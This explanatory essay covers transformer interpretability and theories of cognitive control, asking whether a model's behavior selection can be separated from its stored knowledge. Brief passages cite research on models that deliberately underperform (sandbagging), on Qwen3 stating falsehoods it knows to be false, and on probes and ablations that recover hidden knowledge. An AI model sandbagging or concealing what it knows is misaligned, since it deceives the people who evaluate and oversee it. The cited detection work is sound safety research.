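# Can the components that select behavior in a transformer be separated from the content it stores?

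## How a transformer computes and how researchers intervene in it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment and appending it. Most leading models share one design, the transformer. A transformer can store an answer that it usually does not give. For example, when asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly produces falsehoods but sometimes gives a correct account. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) collected 90 questions of this kind in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. One of the best ways they found to elicit the facts was to drop the formatting that marks a text as a chat and have the model continue a passage in which an "unbiased AI" speaks next. No method they tried eliminated the false answers. The weights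 (the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed in use) were the same with and without the chat formatting, so the model had stored at least some of the facts, and whether it stated them depended on something else.

Does a transformer contain components that select among the answers it could give, separate from those that store the answers? If so, can researchers change the selection without changing the stored answers?

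### One token's path through the network

Take the text "Rome is in", which a model should continue with "Italy". The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, a list of *d* numbers. In current models *d* runs to thousands. Now follow the last token, "in". Its vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a mid-sized model such as Llama-3-8B, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If $x_i$ is the vector at position *i* as it enters a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

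$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i')$$

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads and MLP ("multilayer perceptron") for its feed-forward block. The formulas omit a rescaling step before each block. This picture comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain the whole network.

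A component "reads" the stream when it multiplies the vector there by its own weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output back. A later component can therefore use what an earlier one wrote. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) describe this happening in models they had made to underperform on purpose, where early layers write a signal to underperform along one axis of the stream and a later layer reads that axis as it determines the answer.

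At the start, the vector at "in" holds nothing about Rome. Attention heads bring that information over; they are the only components that move anything between positions. Each head has two jobs and separate weights for each. The query-key (QK) part decides where to look, by scoring every position *j* up to the current one:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

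Here $d_k$ is a constant, the head's internal width, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output-value (OV) part decides what the head copies from those positions:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

If the weight on "Rome" is 0.9, the vector that the head adds to the stream at "in" is mostly a transformed copy of what the stream held at "Rome".

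Induction heads illustrate the two jobs, selecting a position and copying its content. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, a page later, "Ada" again. An earlier head has copied information about "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace". The induction head's QK part matches the new "Ada" to that information and so attends to "Lovelace", and the OV part copies "Lovelace" forward as the likely next token. The same head does this for any pair of tokens, so the name doesn't have to be stored in it.

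The division between QK and OV does not fully separate selection from content. The QK score is computed from the vectors at both positions, so their content affects where the head attends. The OV part can also carry a signal that affects selection later in the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added a vector to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) to make it refuse or comply. They found that freezing every QK weight at its ordinary value reduced the effect by only 8.83%.

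The MLP block works on one position at a time. Written as a sum over its neurons, it looks like this:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Each neuron *u* has a "key" $k_u$, a pattern to compare with the stream, and a "value" $v_u$, a vector to add if the pattern is present. The function *g* sets how strongly the value is added, roughly by letting positive matches through and damping negative ones. Ferrando and colleagues describe the common interpretation of this formula as a memory lookup, in which a vector that represents Rome matches certain keys and the corresponding values push the stream toward Italy. Because of this interpretation, researchers usually start looking for stored facts in the MLP layers.

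At the level of individual heads and neurons, every transformer separates how much is added from what is added. An attention weight $a_{ij}$ scales a copied vector, and a neuron's activation scales a stored one. But this is true of all heads and neurons, whatever their function, and it doesn't show whether a behavior as complex as "answer honestly about Xinjiang" has its own scaling factor.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by a final matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so the contest between "Italy" and "France" comes down to one difference:

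$$\mathrm{logit(Italy)} - \mathrm{logit(France)} = x_{\text{final}} \cdot (u_{\text{Italy}} - u_{\text{France}})$$

where each *u* is that token's column of the unembedding. Since $x_{\text{final}}$ is a sum, researchers can split this difference into a direct contribution from each head and each MLP layer. The split misses whatever a component achieves indirectly, by changing what later components do.

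### Pretraining and post-training

Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the network better predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it treats a question as text to continue, perhaps with another question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the steps in order: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses; preference tuning, which uses people's choices between pairs of its answers; and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes much the same sequence for general-purpose AI.

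If a model learns facts in the first stage of training and behavior in the second, the two may be stored in different places. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the part of this idea about facts. They gave models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied internal vectors from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one, one layer and position at a time, and mapped where this shifted the model's verdict from FALSE toward TRUE. The maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

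That is strong agreement, but the comparison was coarse. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero, so small shifts would not register. In a second test, though, vectors from the post-trained model often failed when copied into the base model, while vectors from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one. Post-training seems to have left the old representations usable and added new ones.

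### Directions and sparse features

A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. In older models of word meaning, for example, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" therefore works as a "capital of" direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models encode most properties as directions. It is unproven, but much practical work relies on it.

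The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Take two sets of prompts, *A* and *B*, that differ in the property of interest, record the activation *h* at a chosen layer and position for each prompt, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B} h(q)$$

The subtraction cancels features the two sets share, and features peculiar to single prompts tend to average out. Cheng and colleagues got a working refusal vector from only 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. But any other difference between the sets also goes into *v*. If the harmful requests are also shorter, for example, *v* is partly a direction for length.

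The formula does not determine whether *v* relates to selection or to content. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, used it on multiple-choice questions, subtracting the average activation at wrong options from the average at correct ones. In eight models instructed to hide what they knew, the direction still identified the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options. This is a clear example of a content direction. Du and colleagues computed directions of both kinds before and after post-training. The direction for true versus false statements hardly changed, while the refusal direction was very different afterward.

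A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and models appear to represent many more properties than that. They can do so by letting the directions overlap slightly, which works as long as few of the properties are present at once. This is called superposition, and researchers have produced it in toy networks and found signs of it in the early layers of real ones. Reading a property along a unit vector *w* means computing $h \cdot w$, so adding $\alpha v$ to *h* changes that reading by $\alpha\,(v \cdot w)$. A strong enough edit along one direction will therefore disturb every property whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

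Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to untangle the overlap. This second, smaller network learns a dictionary of more than *d* vectors and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k(h)\, d_k$$

where *b* is a fixed offset. Its training penalizes both the rebuilding error and the total size of the coefficients $f_k$, so most of them are zero on any given text. The vectors $d_k$ with their coefficients are sparse features, and many of them respond to something a person can name. The rebuilding is imperfect. Ferrando and colleagues cite one measurement that put the missing part at 1 to 15% of the variance, and another in which the errors shifted the model's predictions far more than random noise did. A list of features is thus a good guide to an activation and an incomplete one.

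### Probing, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had a model with 0.6 billion parameters judge whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, yet a probe on its 18th layer ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result shows that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can extract, but it cannot show that the model uses it.

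Nor does a good probe mean that the information was hidden. Villuri and colleagues went on to look at the plain difference between the YES and NO logits, which anyone can read off the output, and it already ranked the conclusions at 0.89. The whole range of differences simply sat on the YES side of zero. Subtracting one constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the question of selection and content this is a suggestive little case, since a single number that said nothing about any particular conclusion had been deciding every answer. (The model was tiny and the task artificial.)

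Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out which components it uses. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average value, or its value on an unrelated input. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. It reports that ablating selected attention heads restored the suppressed ability and left accuracy under honest conditions largely intact. Such a result shows that the heads contributed to the suppression, but not how. A null result shows even less, because other components may compensate for the ablated ones.

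In a well-known example, GPT-2, an old and small model, is given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy "Mary" to the output, and when researchers ablate those heads, backup heads take over the copying. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that ablating all 144 of the model's heads reduced its preference for the right name less than ablating only the 26 heads known to do the task. This makes it hard to say what any one head contributes on its own.

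Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different text. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Paris is in" and saves one MLP layer's output at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on "Rome is in" and replaces the same layer's output at the last token with the saved vector. If the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France", that layer's output carried information that decides between the two countries, at least for this prompt. The flip does not show that the layer stores the fact, because the layer may only pass along what an earlier one retrieved.

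The result of a swap also depends on its direction. Researchers can put a corrupted activation into a clean run and see what breaks, or put a clean activation into a corrupted run and see what recovers. If two heads each carry the answer and either is enough, corrupting one breaks nothing, so the first test makes it look useless even though restoring it in the second recovers everything. The opposite happens if the model needs both heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared how the two procedures rank heads. On the task with the names, the correlation between the rankings fell as low as 0.15 in one version of GPT-2. It was 0.996 on a grammar task where the clean and corrupted sentences differed by a single word, which is a good reason to use closely matched prompts.

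A deeper worry is that the intervention puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a two-dimensional example. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius *r* around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives a patched activation of (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle at a distance of about 1.41*r* from the origin. They found such departures in real models with three common methods, including patching along a difference in means. The departures are often harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. But they can also activate a normally inactive pathway, so that the output changes as the researcher predicted but for the wrong reason. Researchers dispute how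 often this happens when patching a single direction, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts.

A single intervention therefore shows little about what a component does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, recommends checking that patching the component restores the behavior, that ablating it destroys the behavior, and that both results hold on examples not used to find the component. Even these tests are not enough for a case like Qwen3, because a component could pass all of them for the answers about Xinjiang, yet editing it could still change what the model says about the capital of Italy.

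## What a control signal is in theories of cognitive control

The idea that one part of a system could choose among answers stored in another part is older than language models. Psychologists define cognitive control as the ability to pursue a goal despite a stronger competing habit. Since 1990, an influential family of theories has explained this ability with signals that favor one pathway in the brain over another but do not contain the answer. The theories are precise enough to show how such a signal could work, but researchers still dispute whether the brain uses one.

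### The Stroop model

When people are asked to name the ink color of the word GREEN printed in red, they answer correctly but slowly. Naming the color of a plain patch takes 550 to 650 milliseconds, and a conflicting word adds about 100. Reading a color word takes only 350 to 450 milliseconds, and the ink color has practically no effect on it. Psychologists call this interference the Stroop effect, after J. Ridley Stroop, who described it in 1935. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a small neural network that reproduces the effect.

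The usual explanation at the time was that reading is automatic and color naming is controlled, a difference in kind. MacLeod and Dunbar challenged this in 1988 by teaching people to call arbitrary shapes by color names. After one day of practice, the ink color interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes did not affect naming the ink, so color naming looked like the automatic process. After 20 days, the interference had reversed. A simpler explanation, that the word interferes because it is processed faster than the color, also fails, because seeing the color 400 milliseconds before the word does not slow reading. Cohen and colleagues concluded that interference depends on the relative strength of the two pathways, and that practice strengthens a pathway.

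Their network has one pathway for ink colors and one for words. Each runs from input units through a pair of hidden units to two shared output units, "red" and "green", and the network responds once enough evidence has built up for one of them. They trained it on one stimulus at a time, never on a conflicting word and color, and showed it words about ten times as often as colors. The excitatory weights from input to hidden units all started at 2 and ended at 2.63 for words and 2.20 for colors, so without instructions the network reads the word.

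Two more units represent the tasks "name the color" and "read the word". The hidden units have a strongly negative resting bias, so a stimulus alone barely activates them. An active task unit adds the same amount of input to every hidden unit in its pathway, just enough to cancel the bias. Cohen and colleagues call this effect "strictly modulatory" because the task unit gives the pathway no information about which color is present.

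### A toy calculation

The following is a toy, with rounder numbers than the real model and without its noise, its inhibitory connections or its learned output weights. Every hidden unit has a resting bias of −4. A stimulus adds 2 to its own unit in the color pathway, or 3 to its own unit in the stronger word pathway. The color-naming signal adds 4 to both color units, whatever the ink. Each unit's activation is the logistic function of its total input *z*:

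$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A pathway supports its answer to the extent that the unit for the stimulus is more active than the other unit in the pair.

| Pathway | Color-naming signal | Stimulated unit | Other unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | off | σ(−2) = 0.12 | σ(−4) = 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Word | off | σ(−1) = 0.27 | σ(−4) = 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Color | on | σ(2) = 0.88 | σ(0) = 0.50 | 0.38 |
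| Word | on | σ(−1) = 0.27 | σ(−4) = 0.02 | 0.25 |

When the word GREEN appears in red ink, "green" beats "red" by 0.25 to 0.10 with the signal off, but "red" wins by 0.38 to 0.25 with it on. The signal reverses the result even though it adds the same amount, 4, to the unit for red and the unit for green. The same signal would make "green" win for RED in green ink. With no stimulus, both color units are at 0.50 and the signal favors neither answer.

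All of this depends on the bend in the logistic curve. If the hidden units were linear, the two 4s would cancel in the subtraction, leaving a difference of 2 for color and 3 for words with or without the signal, and the word would always determine the response. The curve is about 14 times steeper at 0 than at −4, so a constant signal changes how much difference the stimulus makes. The size of the signal also matters. A signal of 10 would drive both color units close to 1 and shrink the difference between them to 0.002, far smaller than with no signal.

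The word pathway stays at 0.25 throughout. The margin for "red" is therefore 0.13 when the word is GREEN, 0.38 when a row of Xs replaces the word, and 0.63 when the word is RED. In the real model, evidence builds up more slowly when the margin is smaller, which causes the delay.

A transformer's MLP neurons have roughly the same structure. A vector added to the residual stream shifts each neuron's input by a fixed amount, and the function *g* then determines how much the rest of the input affects the neuron's output. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out a signal of this kind.

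The Stroop model shows that a control signal that doesn't contain the answer is enough to produce the human pattern of results. It cannot show that a learning system would develop such a signal, because Cohen and colleagues set the connections from the task units by hand, made them uniform within each pathway and kept training from changing them (they mention other simulations in which the network could learn them). The model also didn't test whether the brain separates the control signal from the answer.

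### Biased competition and guided activation

Neuroscientists studying vision arrived at a similar idea from recordings of single neurons. In a typical experiment, people look at an array of letters and report only those in one color, such as black. According to *Neural mechanisms of selective visual attention* (Desimone and Duncan, 1995), objects compete in several brain systems at once, and biasing signals resolve the competition in favor of whatever is relevant to current behavior. The competition is local, between neurons that inhibit one another. A modest signal favoring the neurons for black letters is enough to resolve it, because those neurons then suppress the others.

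Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, extended this from vision to behavior in general. In their theory, called guided activation, the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the frontal lobes) maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and the means to achieve it. This pattern sends bias signals to the areas that handle perception, memory and movement. They describe the role of the prefrontal cortex as "modulatory rather than transmissive" and compare it to a railroad switch operator. The trains carry information from stimulus to response along tracks elsewhere in the brain, and the operator sets the switches without handling the cargo.

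Some of the best evidence comes from people with damage to the prefrontal cortex. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the subject sorts cards by color, shape or number, and the experimenter periodically changes the rule. Patients with prefrontal damage learn the first rule without much difficulty but fail to adapt when it changes. They also do badly on the Stroop task, especially when the instructions vary often. Miller and Cohen mention a patient who, when making coffee, stirred it before adding the cream. The patient could still do each step but could no longer put them in order. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex is not simply one of the places where skills are stored, because damage to it would then destroy skills.

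A monkey experiment by Tomita and colleagues, which Miller and Cohen describe, bears more directly on stored answers. The monkeys had learned pairs of pictures, and on seeing one had to recall its partner. The researchers cut the fibers between the visual memory areas of the two hemispheres but left the prefrontal connection intact, then showed a picture to one hemisphere only. Neurons in the other hemisphere's memory area, which received no direct visual input from the picture, still responded according to its partner, with a delay. This activity disappeared after the researchers cut the prefrontal connection too. So a signal from the prefrontal cortex can call up a memory stored elsewhere. The experiment fits the railroad comparison badly, though, because the only route left after the first cut ran through the prefrontal cortex, and the signal had to indicate which picture the monkey had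 seen.

Guided activation also explains self-restraint without the usual dedicated mechanism for suppressing the wrong response, since supporting the right one is enough. Jonathan Cohen, who worked on both theories, later defended this view in *The Wiley Handbook of Cognitive Control* (Cohen, 2017). He argues that supporting one process should be easier than inhibiting all its rivals, and notes that long-range inhibitory connections are scarce in the brain. He concedes that theory alone may never distinguish this account from one based on targeted inhibition. He also accepts that the brain has a general mechanism for halting responses, which involves a small structure called the subthalamic nucleus.

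Practice can make the control signal unnecessary, because the connections along a pathway strengthen when the prefrontal cortex selects it repeatedly. Miller and Cohen distinguish control through ongoing activity, which can change quickly, from control through altered connections, which takes longer to establish but lasts. A preference for one pathway can therefore begin as a temporary signal and end up stored in the same connections that hold the associations.

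### What the signal must still represent

A control signal has to represent something in order to favor one task over another. The color-naming unit has no information about whether the ink is red, but it does represent that the task is to name colors. Control signals in the brain also have to represent the task. In one experiment that Miller and Cohen review, a monkey used two different rules to work out from a cue where a target would appear, and up to half of the neurons in its lateral prefrontal cortex changed their activity depending on which rule it was using.

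A control signal is an internal state that changes which of several available responses is selected. It does this "without storing content" in the sense that it doesn't specify the content of the response. In the toy example, someone who could observe only the task units would know that the answer would be the name of the ink color, but would have an even chance of guessing which color. The content store is the set of weights from which a fact or association can be retrieved. Here it is the connections along the color pathway, which hold the association between red ink and the word "red".

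To tell a control signal from a stored answer, an experimenter needs at least two stimuli that call for different responses under the same rule. The Stroop task has them, but some well-known illustrations do not. Miller and Cohen ask the reader to imagine crossing a street in England, where the habit of looking left first is dangerous. To look right, a visitor has to keep in mind that this is England, and a visitor who forgets will go back to looking left. But there is only one stimulus here, the curb, and "in England, look right" already names the response, so anyone who could read the signal could predict which way the visitor would look. Miller and Cohen themselves describe the prefrontal pattern as including information about the appropriate action.

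Visual search is an intermediate case. The signal that favors black letters has to represent the color black, which is a fact about the target, but it doesn't determine which letter the person will report.

A theory of control must also explain what sets the control signal. If an inner agent has to understand the situation before it can activate the right task unit, the theory still has to explain how that agent works. Psychologists call this agent a homunculus. Cohen and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that another module interprets the instructions and passes on the result.

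### Input gates and output gates

*Making working memory work* (O'Reilly and Frank, 2006) addresses the homunculus problem with a model that learns when to change its goals. The model has to maintain a goal despite distractions but replace it when circumstances change, and one fixed setting cannot do both. It therefore uses gates, components whose state determines whether, or how strongly, information from another component reaches the output or the next stage of processing. In the model, the prefrontal cortex holds the information and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that also help select movements, operate the gates. Bursts of dopamine strengthen the gating decisions that led to success.

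There are two kinds of gate on memory. An input gate controls whether new information enters working memory. An output gate controls which of the stored items influences what happens next. Stripped to essentials, with a single memory slot *m*, new information *x*, and gates *g* and *o* between 0 and 1, the arrangement is

$$m_t = g_t\,x_t + (1-g_t)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = o_t\,m_t$$

where *r* is what the rest of the system receives. If *g* is 0, the old memory survives unchanged. If *o* is 0, the memory is still there but has no effect on behavior, which is a state worth keeping in mind for models that store a fact and do not state it. Neither *g* nor *o* contains the remembered item. Engineers have used the same device in recurrent networks since the 1990s, and researchers have more recently looked for gates in trained transformers and given language models Stroop tests.

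Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, designed a task that engages each gate separately. Participants keep one letter and one symbol in mind, say "O" and "%". When an "X" appears, they report whether it matches the stored item of the same type, in this case the letter. The output gate must select "O" rather than "%" for the comparison, and a third gate, which controls the response, selects "different". If the "X" has a red frame, the input gate must also let it replace the "O" in memory. If the frame is blue, participants make the same comparison but keep the "O" in memory.

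People responded more slowly whenever the demand on any gate changed from the previous trial. Changing two together slowed them by less than the sum of the separate delays, as expected if the gates work partly in parallel. Recordings of electrical activity at the scalp also showed a distinct pattern for each gate, with overlapping timing. These results are good evidence that storing an item, using it and acting on it are separable operations in people, but weaker evidence about anatomy, because scalp recordings provide little information about structures as deep as the basal ganglia.

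Chatham and Badre (2015) reviewed evidence that the basal ganglia can gate both the input and the output of working memory. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire steadily and inhibit their targets, so in the simplest account a gate opens when they fall silent. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* (Humphries, 2025) complicates this account by pointing out that many of these neurons increase their activity during behavior. Humphries proposes that each output neuron sets the weight on a fixed pattern of effects, which its connections determine. If he is right, the basal ganglia blend these patterns more than they open and close gates, though their output is still a set of weights.

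### Objections from neuroscience

Some neuroscientists reject the idea that the prefrontal cortex is mainly a controller. Wood and Grafman argued in 2003 that it stores knowledge as memories of whole sequences of events, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. They see apparent control as the retrieval of such a sequence. Their account fits the behavior of the patient who stirred the coffee before adding the cream just as well as guided activation does, since the damage could have erased part of the stored sequence for making coffee.

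Miller and Cohen can accept much of this. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex already learns rules and stores them in its connections, and a rule for making coffee is not very different from a memory of how to make it. Their main disagreement with Wood and Grafman is whether damage removes the knowledge or only the ability to use it. Guided activation would gain support if a patient could put pictures of the steps in the right order but still stirred too early, while failure at both tasks would favor Wood and Grafman. Either way, the objection is about where control is located. A single region could both store knowledge and send signals that decide which response wins, in which case an experimenter would learn little about either function by removing the region.

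Mixed selectivity is harder for these theories to accommodate, because no single neuron in a population that has it is the control component. Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that many prefrontal neurons in monkeys respond to combinations of task, stimulus and response, in ways that are not the sum of their responses to each part. Miller and Cohen had already cited an example from Asaad and colleagues, who trained monkeys to look left or right depending on which of two objects they saw, and reversed the pairing between blocks of trials. The most common kind of neuron, 44% of those recorded, responded to a particular pairing, such as object A meaning "left". Relatively few neurons responded to the object or the direction alone.

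There is a good reason for a brain to mix signals in this way. Let *c* be 0 or 1 for the object and *r* be 0 or 1 for the rule, and suppose that changing the rule reverses the correct response. The response is then

$$y = c + r - 2cr$$

No weighted sum of *c* and *r* alone can produce the product *cr*, so some neuron has to respond to the combination. The toy Stroop network has such neurons too. Ink color raises a hidden unit's activation by 0.38 when the signal is on and by 0.10 when it is off, so the effects of color and signal are not additive. A control signal should therefore produce mixed neurons in the places that receive it. Asaad and colleagues found them in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is a problem for guided activation because the signal is supposed to come from there.

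Some theorists conclude that control needs no code of its own, because a large, randomly connected network already contains enough combinations for a later stage to read out whatever a task requires. In a 2017 chapter, Cohen replies that people can carry out a new instruction at once, and it is unclear how a random network could select the right combination among so many without practice. This seems a fair challenge, but it doesn't establish that control has its own code, and Cohen leaves open which kind of code the brain uses.

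Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, also in 2013, questioned the need for an input gate. Their monkeys watched a field of colored moving dots and reported either the color or the motion, depending on a cue. A gate at the entrance should keep out the feature that did not matter. Both features turned up in the prefrontal recordings anyway, whichever one the animal was reporting. The researchers then trained a recurrent network on the same task and took it apart. In each context *c* the network has a selection vector $s_c$, and a brief input *u* has a lasting effect on the choice of about

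$$\Delta = s_c \cdot u$$

The cue changes the network's state and with it the vector $s_c$. Even a large irrelevant input dies away, because it is nearly perpendicular to $s_c$.

This result removes the separate gate but keeps the control signal. The cue is the same whether the right answer is left or right, so it changes which evidence determines the response without specifying the response itself. Without a separate gate, a surgeon or someone editing a network has no part to remove that would disable selection and nothing else. Chatham and Badre argue that the evidence for gates in the basal ganglia constrains models that rely only on recurrent dynamics in the cortex. That evidence concerns what enters and leaves working memory, whereas Mante's monkeys were judging a picture in front of them, so the brain may well use both gates and recurrent dynamics.

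The most general objection is that the brain has no particular controller. Zhou, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, argue that matching each component of control to its own region fits poorly with the evidence for distributed processing. They favor network control theory, which borrows its mathematics from engineering. In its simplest form,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

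where *x* is the activity of every region, *A* describes the connections between them, *u* is the control input and *B* determines which regions receive it. Researchers can use this to estimate how much input, in which places and at what times, would move the whole brain toward the pattern that a task requires. Every region then counts as a controller to some degree. Zhou and colleagues see this as compatible with much of the older work, since the regions that come out as efficient controllers have strongly recurrent connections that spread top-down signals well.

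However, a control signal means something different in each theory. The equation is linear, so the effect of *u* adds to the effect of the stimulus, as the 4s did when the toy's hidden units were linear. Such an input can't make a network more responsive to ink than to words. It can only push activity toward a chosen pattern, and a researcher has to know the pattern already to calculate the push. If the pattern includes the response, the signal specifies the answer.

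## What would count as separating control from content

The claim that a model keeps control separate from content can mean at least three things. Representational separation means that a researcher can read the two from different directions or subspaces of the activations. Causal separation means that changing either one leaves the other intact. Structural separation means that the two depend on different weights or components, so someone can edit either alone. Evidence for one kind of separation is often weak evidence for the next.

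Two features can have separate representations in a model without being causally separate. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked language models whether actions were acceptable, sometimes citing a social rule and sometimes pointing to the consequences. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction tracked the style of the question and another tracked the correct verdict, and their readings had a correlation of 0.03. Yet adding the style direction to the activations changed the verdicts. Where "acceptable" was correct, it raised the log odds of that answer by 2.0 on rule-framed questions and lowered them by 0.6 on consequence-framed ones. The low correlation was also partly due to the study's design, because Shi balanced the styles across the verdicts, and in such a dataset a direction that tracks style closely can't also track the verdict closely.

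A toy example shows causal separation without structural separation. Let *c* be a control value and *k* a content value, and suppose that a layer stores them in two neurons with activations

$$n_1 = c + k, \qquad n_2 = c - k$$

Later layers recover the control signal *c* as half the sum of the two neurons' activations and the content *k* as half their difference. Adding 1 to both activations raises *c* by 1 and leaves *k* unchanged, while adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second raises *k* by 1 and leaves *c* unchanged. But deleting the first neuron changes both, turning *c* into (*c* − *k*)/2 and *k* into (*k* − *c*)/2. Control and content are therefore not structurally separated, since neither neuron is the control component. An editor could still remove *c* alone by adjusting the weights of both neurons together.

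### A two-way test

A model might know the world's capitals but usually claim not to. To test for causal separation, a researcher would intervene on the supposed control signal and measure the effect on both behavior and knowledge, then intervene on the content and measure both again.

Behavior here has to mean how often the model gives an answer, regardless of what the answer is. Otherwise every successful edit of a fact would count as a change in behavior. Knowledge has to be measured separately from the output the model selects, because a model that outputs "I don't know" would otherwise score zero however much information it stored. The stored information and the output can differ widely. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had output a wrong one.

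For the capitals, let $\Delta_B$ be the change in the share of questions that the model answers, and $\Delta_K$ the share of capitals that the knowledge measure no longer gets right. Each intervention then has a score, the wanted effect minus the unwanted one:

$$s_{\text{control}} = \Delta_B - \Delta_K, \qquad s_{\text{content}} = \Delta_K - \Delta_B$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Intervention | Change in behavior | Change in knowledge | Score |
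|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | on control | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Clean | on content | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| One-way | on control | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| One-way | on content | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Entangled | on control | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Entangled | on content | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Causal separation requires both scores to be high, so the lower score is the one to judge it by. An average would give the one-way case 0.54 and hide that half the test failed. Both scores are still worth reporting, because 0.85 may be enough for someone who only wants to change the model's behavior without damaging its knowledge.

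The one-way pattern would arise if the model computed its control signal from the capital it had retrieved. Some such dependence is desirable, because a model can't avoid a topic without recognizing it. The content intervention should therefore change the answer but keep the topic, for example by replacing Canberra with Sydney as the capital of Australia.

*RAVEL* (2024) is a precedent for this sort of scoring. It is a benchmark for methods that try to change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. *SAEBench* (2025) describes a typical task, which is to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. *RAVEL* averages a score for making the intended change and a score for leaving other attributes unchanged, and it acknowledges that some pairs of attributes may not be fully separable in a given model. However, it only tests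 whether facts can be separated from each other, not from whatever selects among them.

The entries in such a table mean little without a comparison to arbitrary interventions. When Shi added the style direction at moderate strength, the log odds moved by 1.715 on average, but two random vectors moved them by 0.778 and 0.640, or around 40% as much. Small samples are also a problem, because with 100 questions and accuracy near 0.90, the margin of error is about 0.06 either way, too large to distinguish a loss of 0.03 from none.

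### The same signal for every answer

A model could pass the two-way test without having a control signal. For example, it could have a separate switch for outputting each capital, such as "Canberra" or "Ottawa". Turning on all the switches would make the model answer and leave the facts stored elsewhere intact, even though the switches are themselves a list of answers and therefore content.

The test therefore needs a further requirement, which the color-naming signal in the Stroop model met: the control value must be the same whatever the answer is. If *c* is the control value and *a* the correct answer, then among questions asked under the same instructions

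$$P(c \mid a) = P(c)$$

If control is separate from content, a probe trained to predict the answer from the control signal should fail, and copying the signal from a question about Australia into one about Canada should yield "Ottawa".

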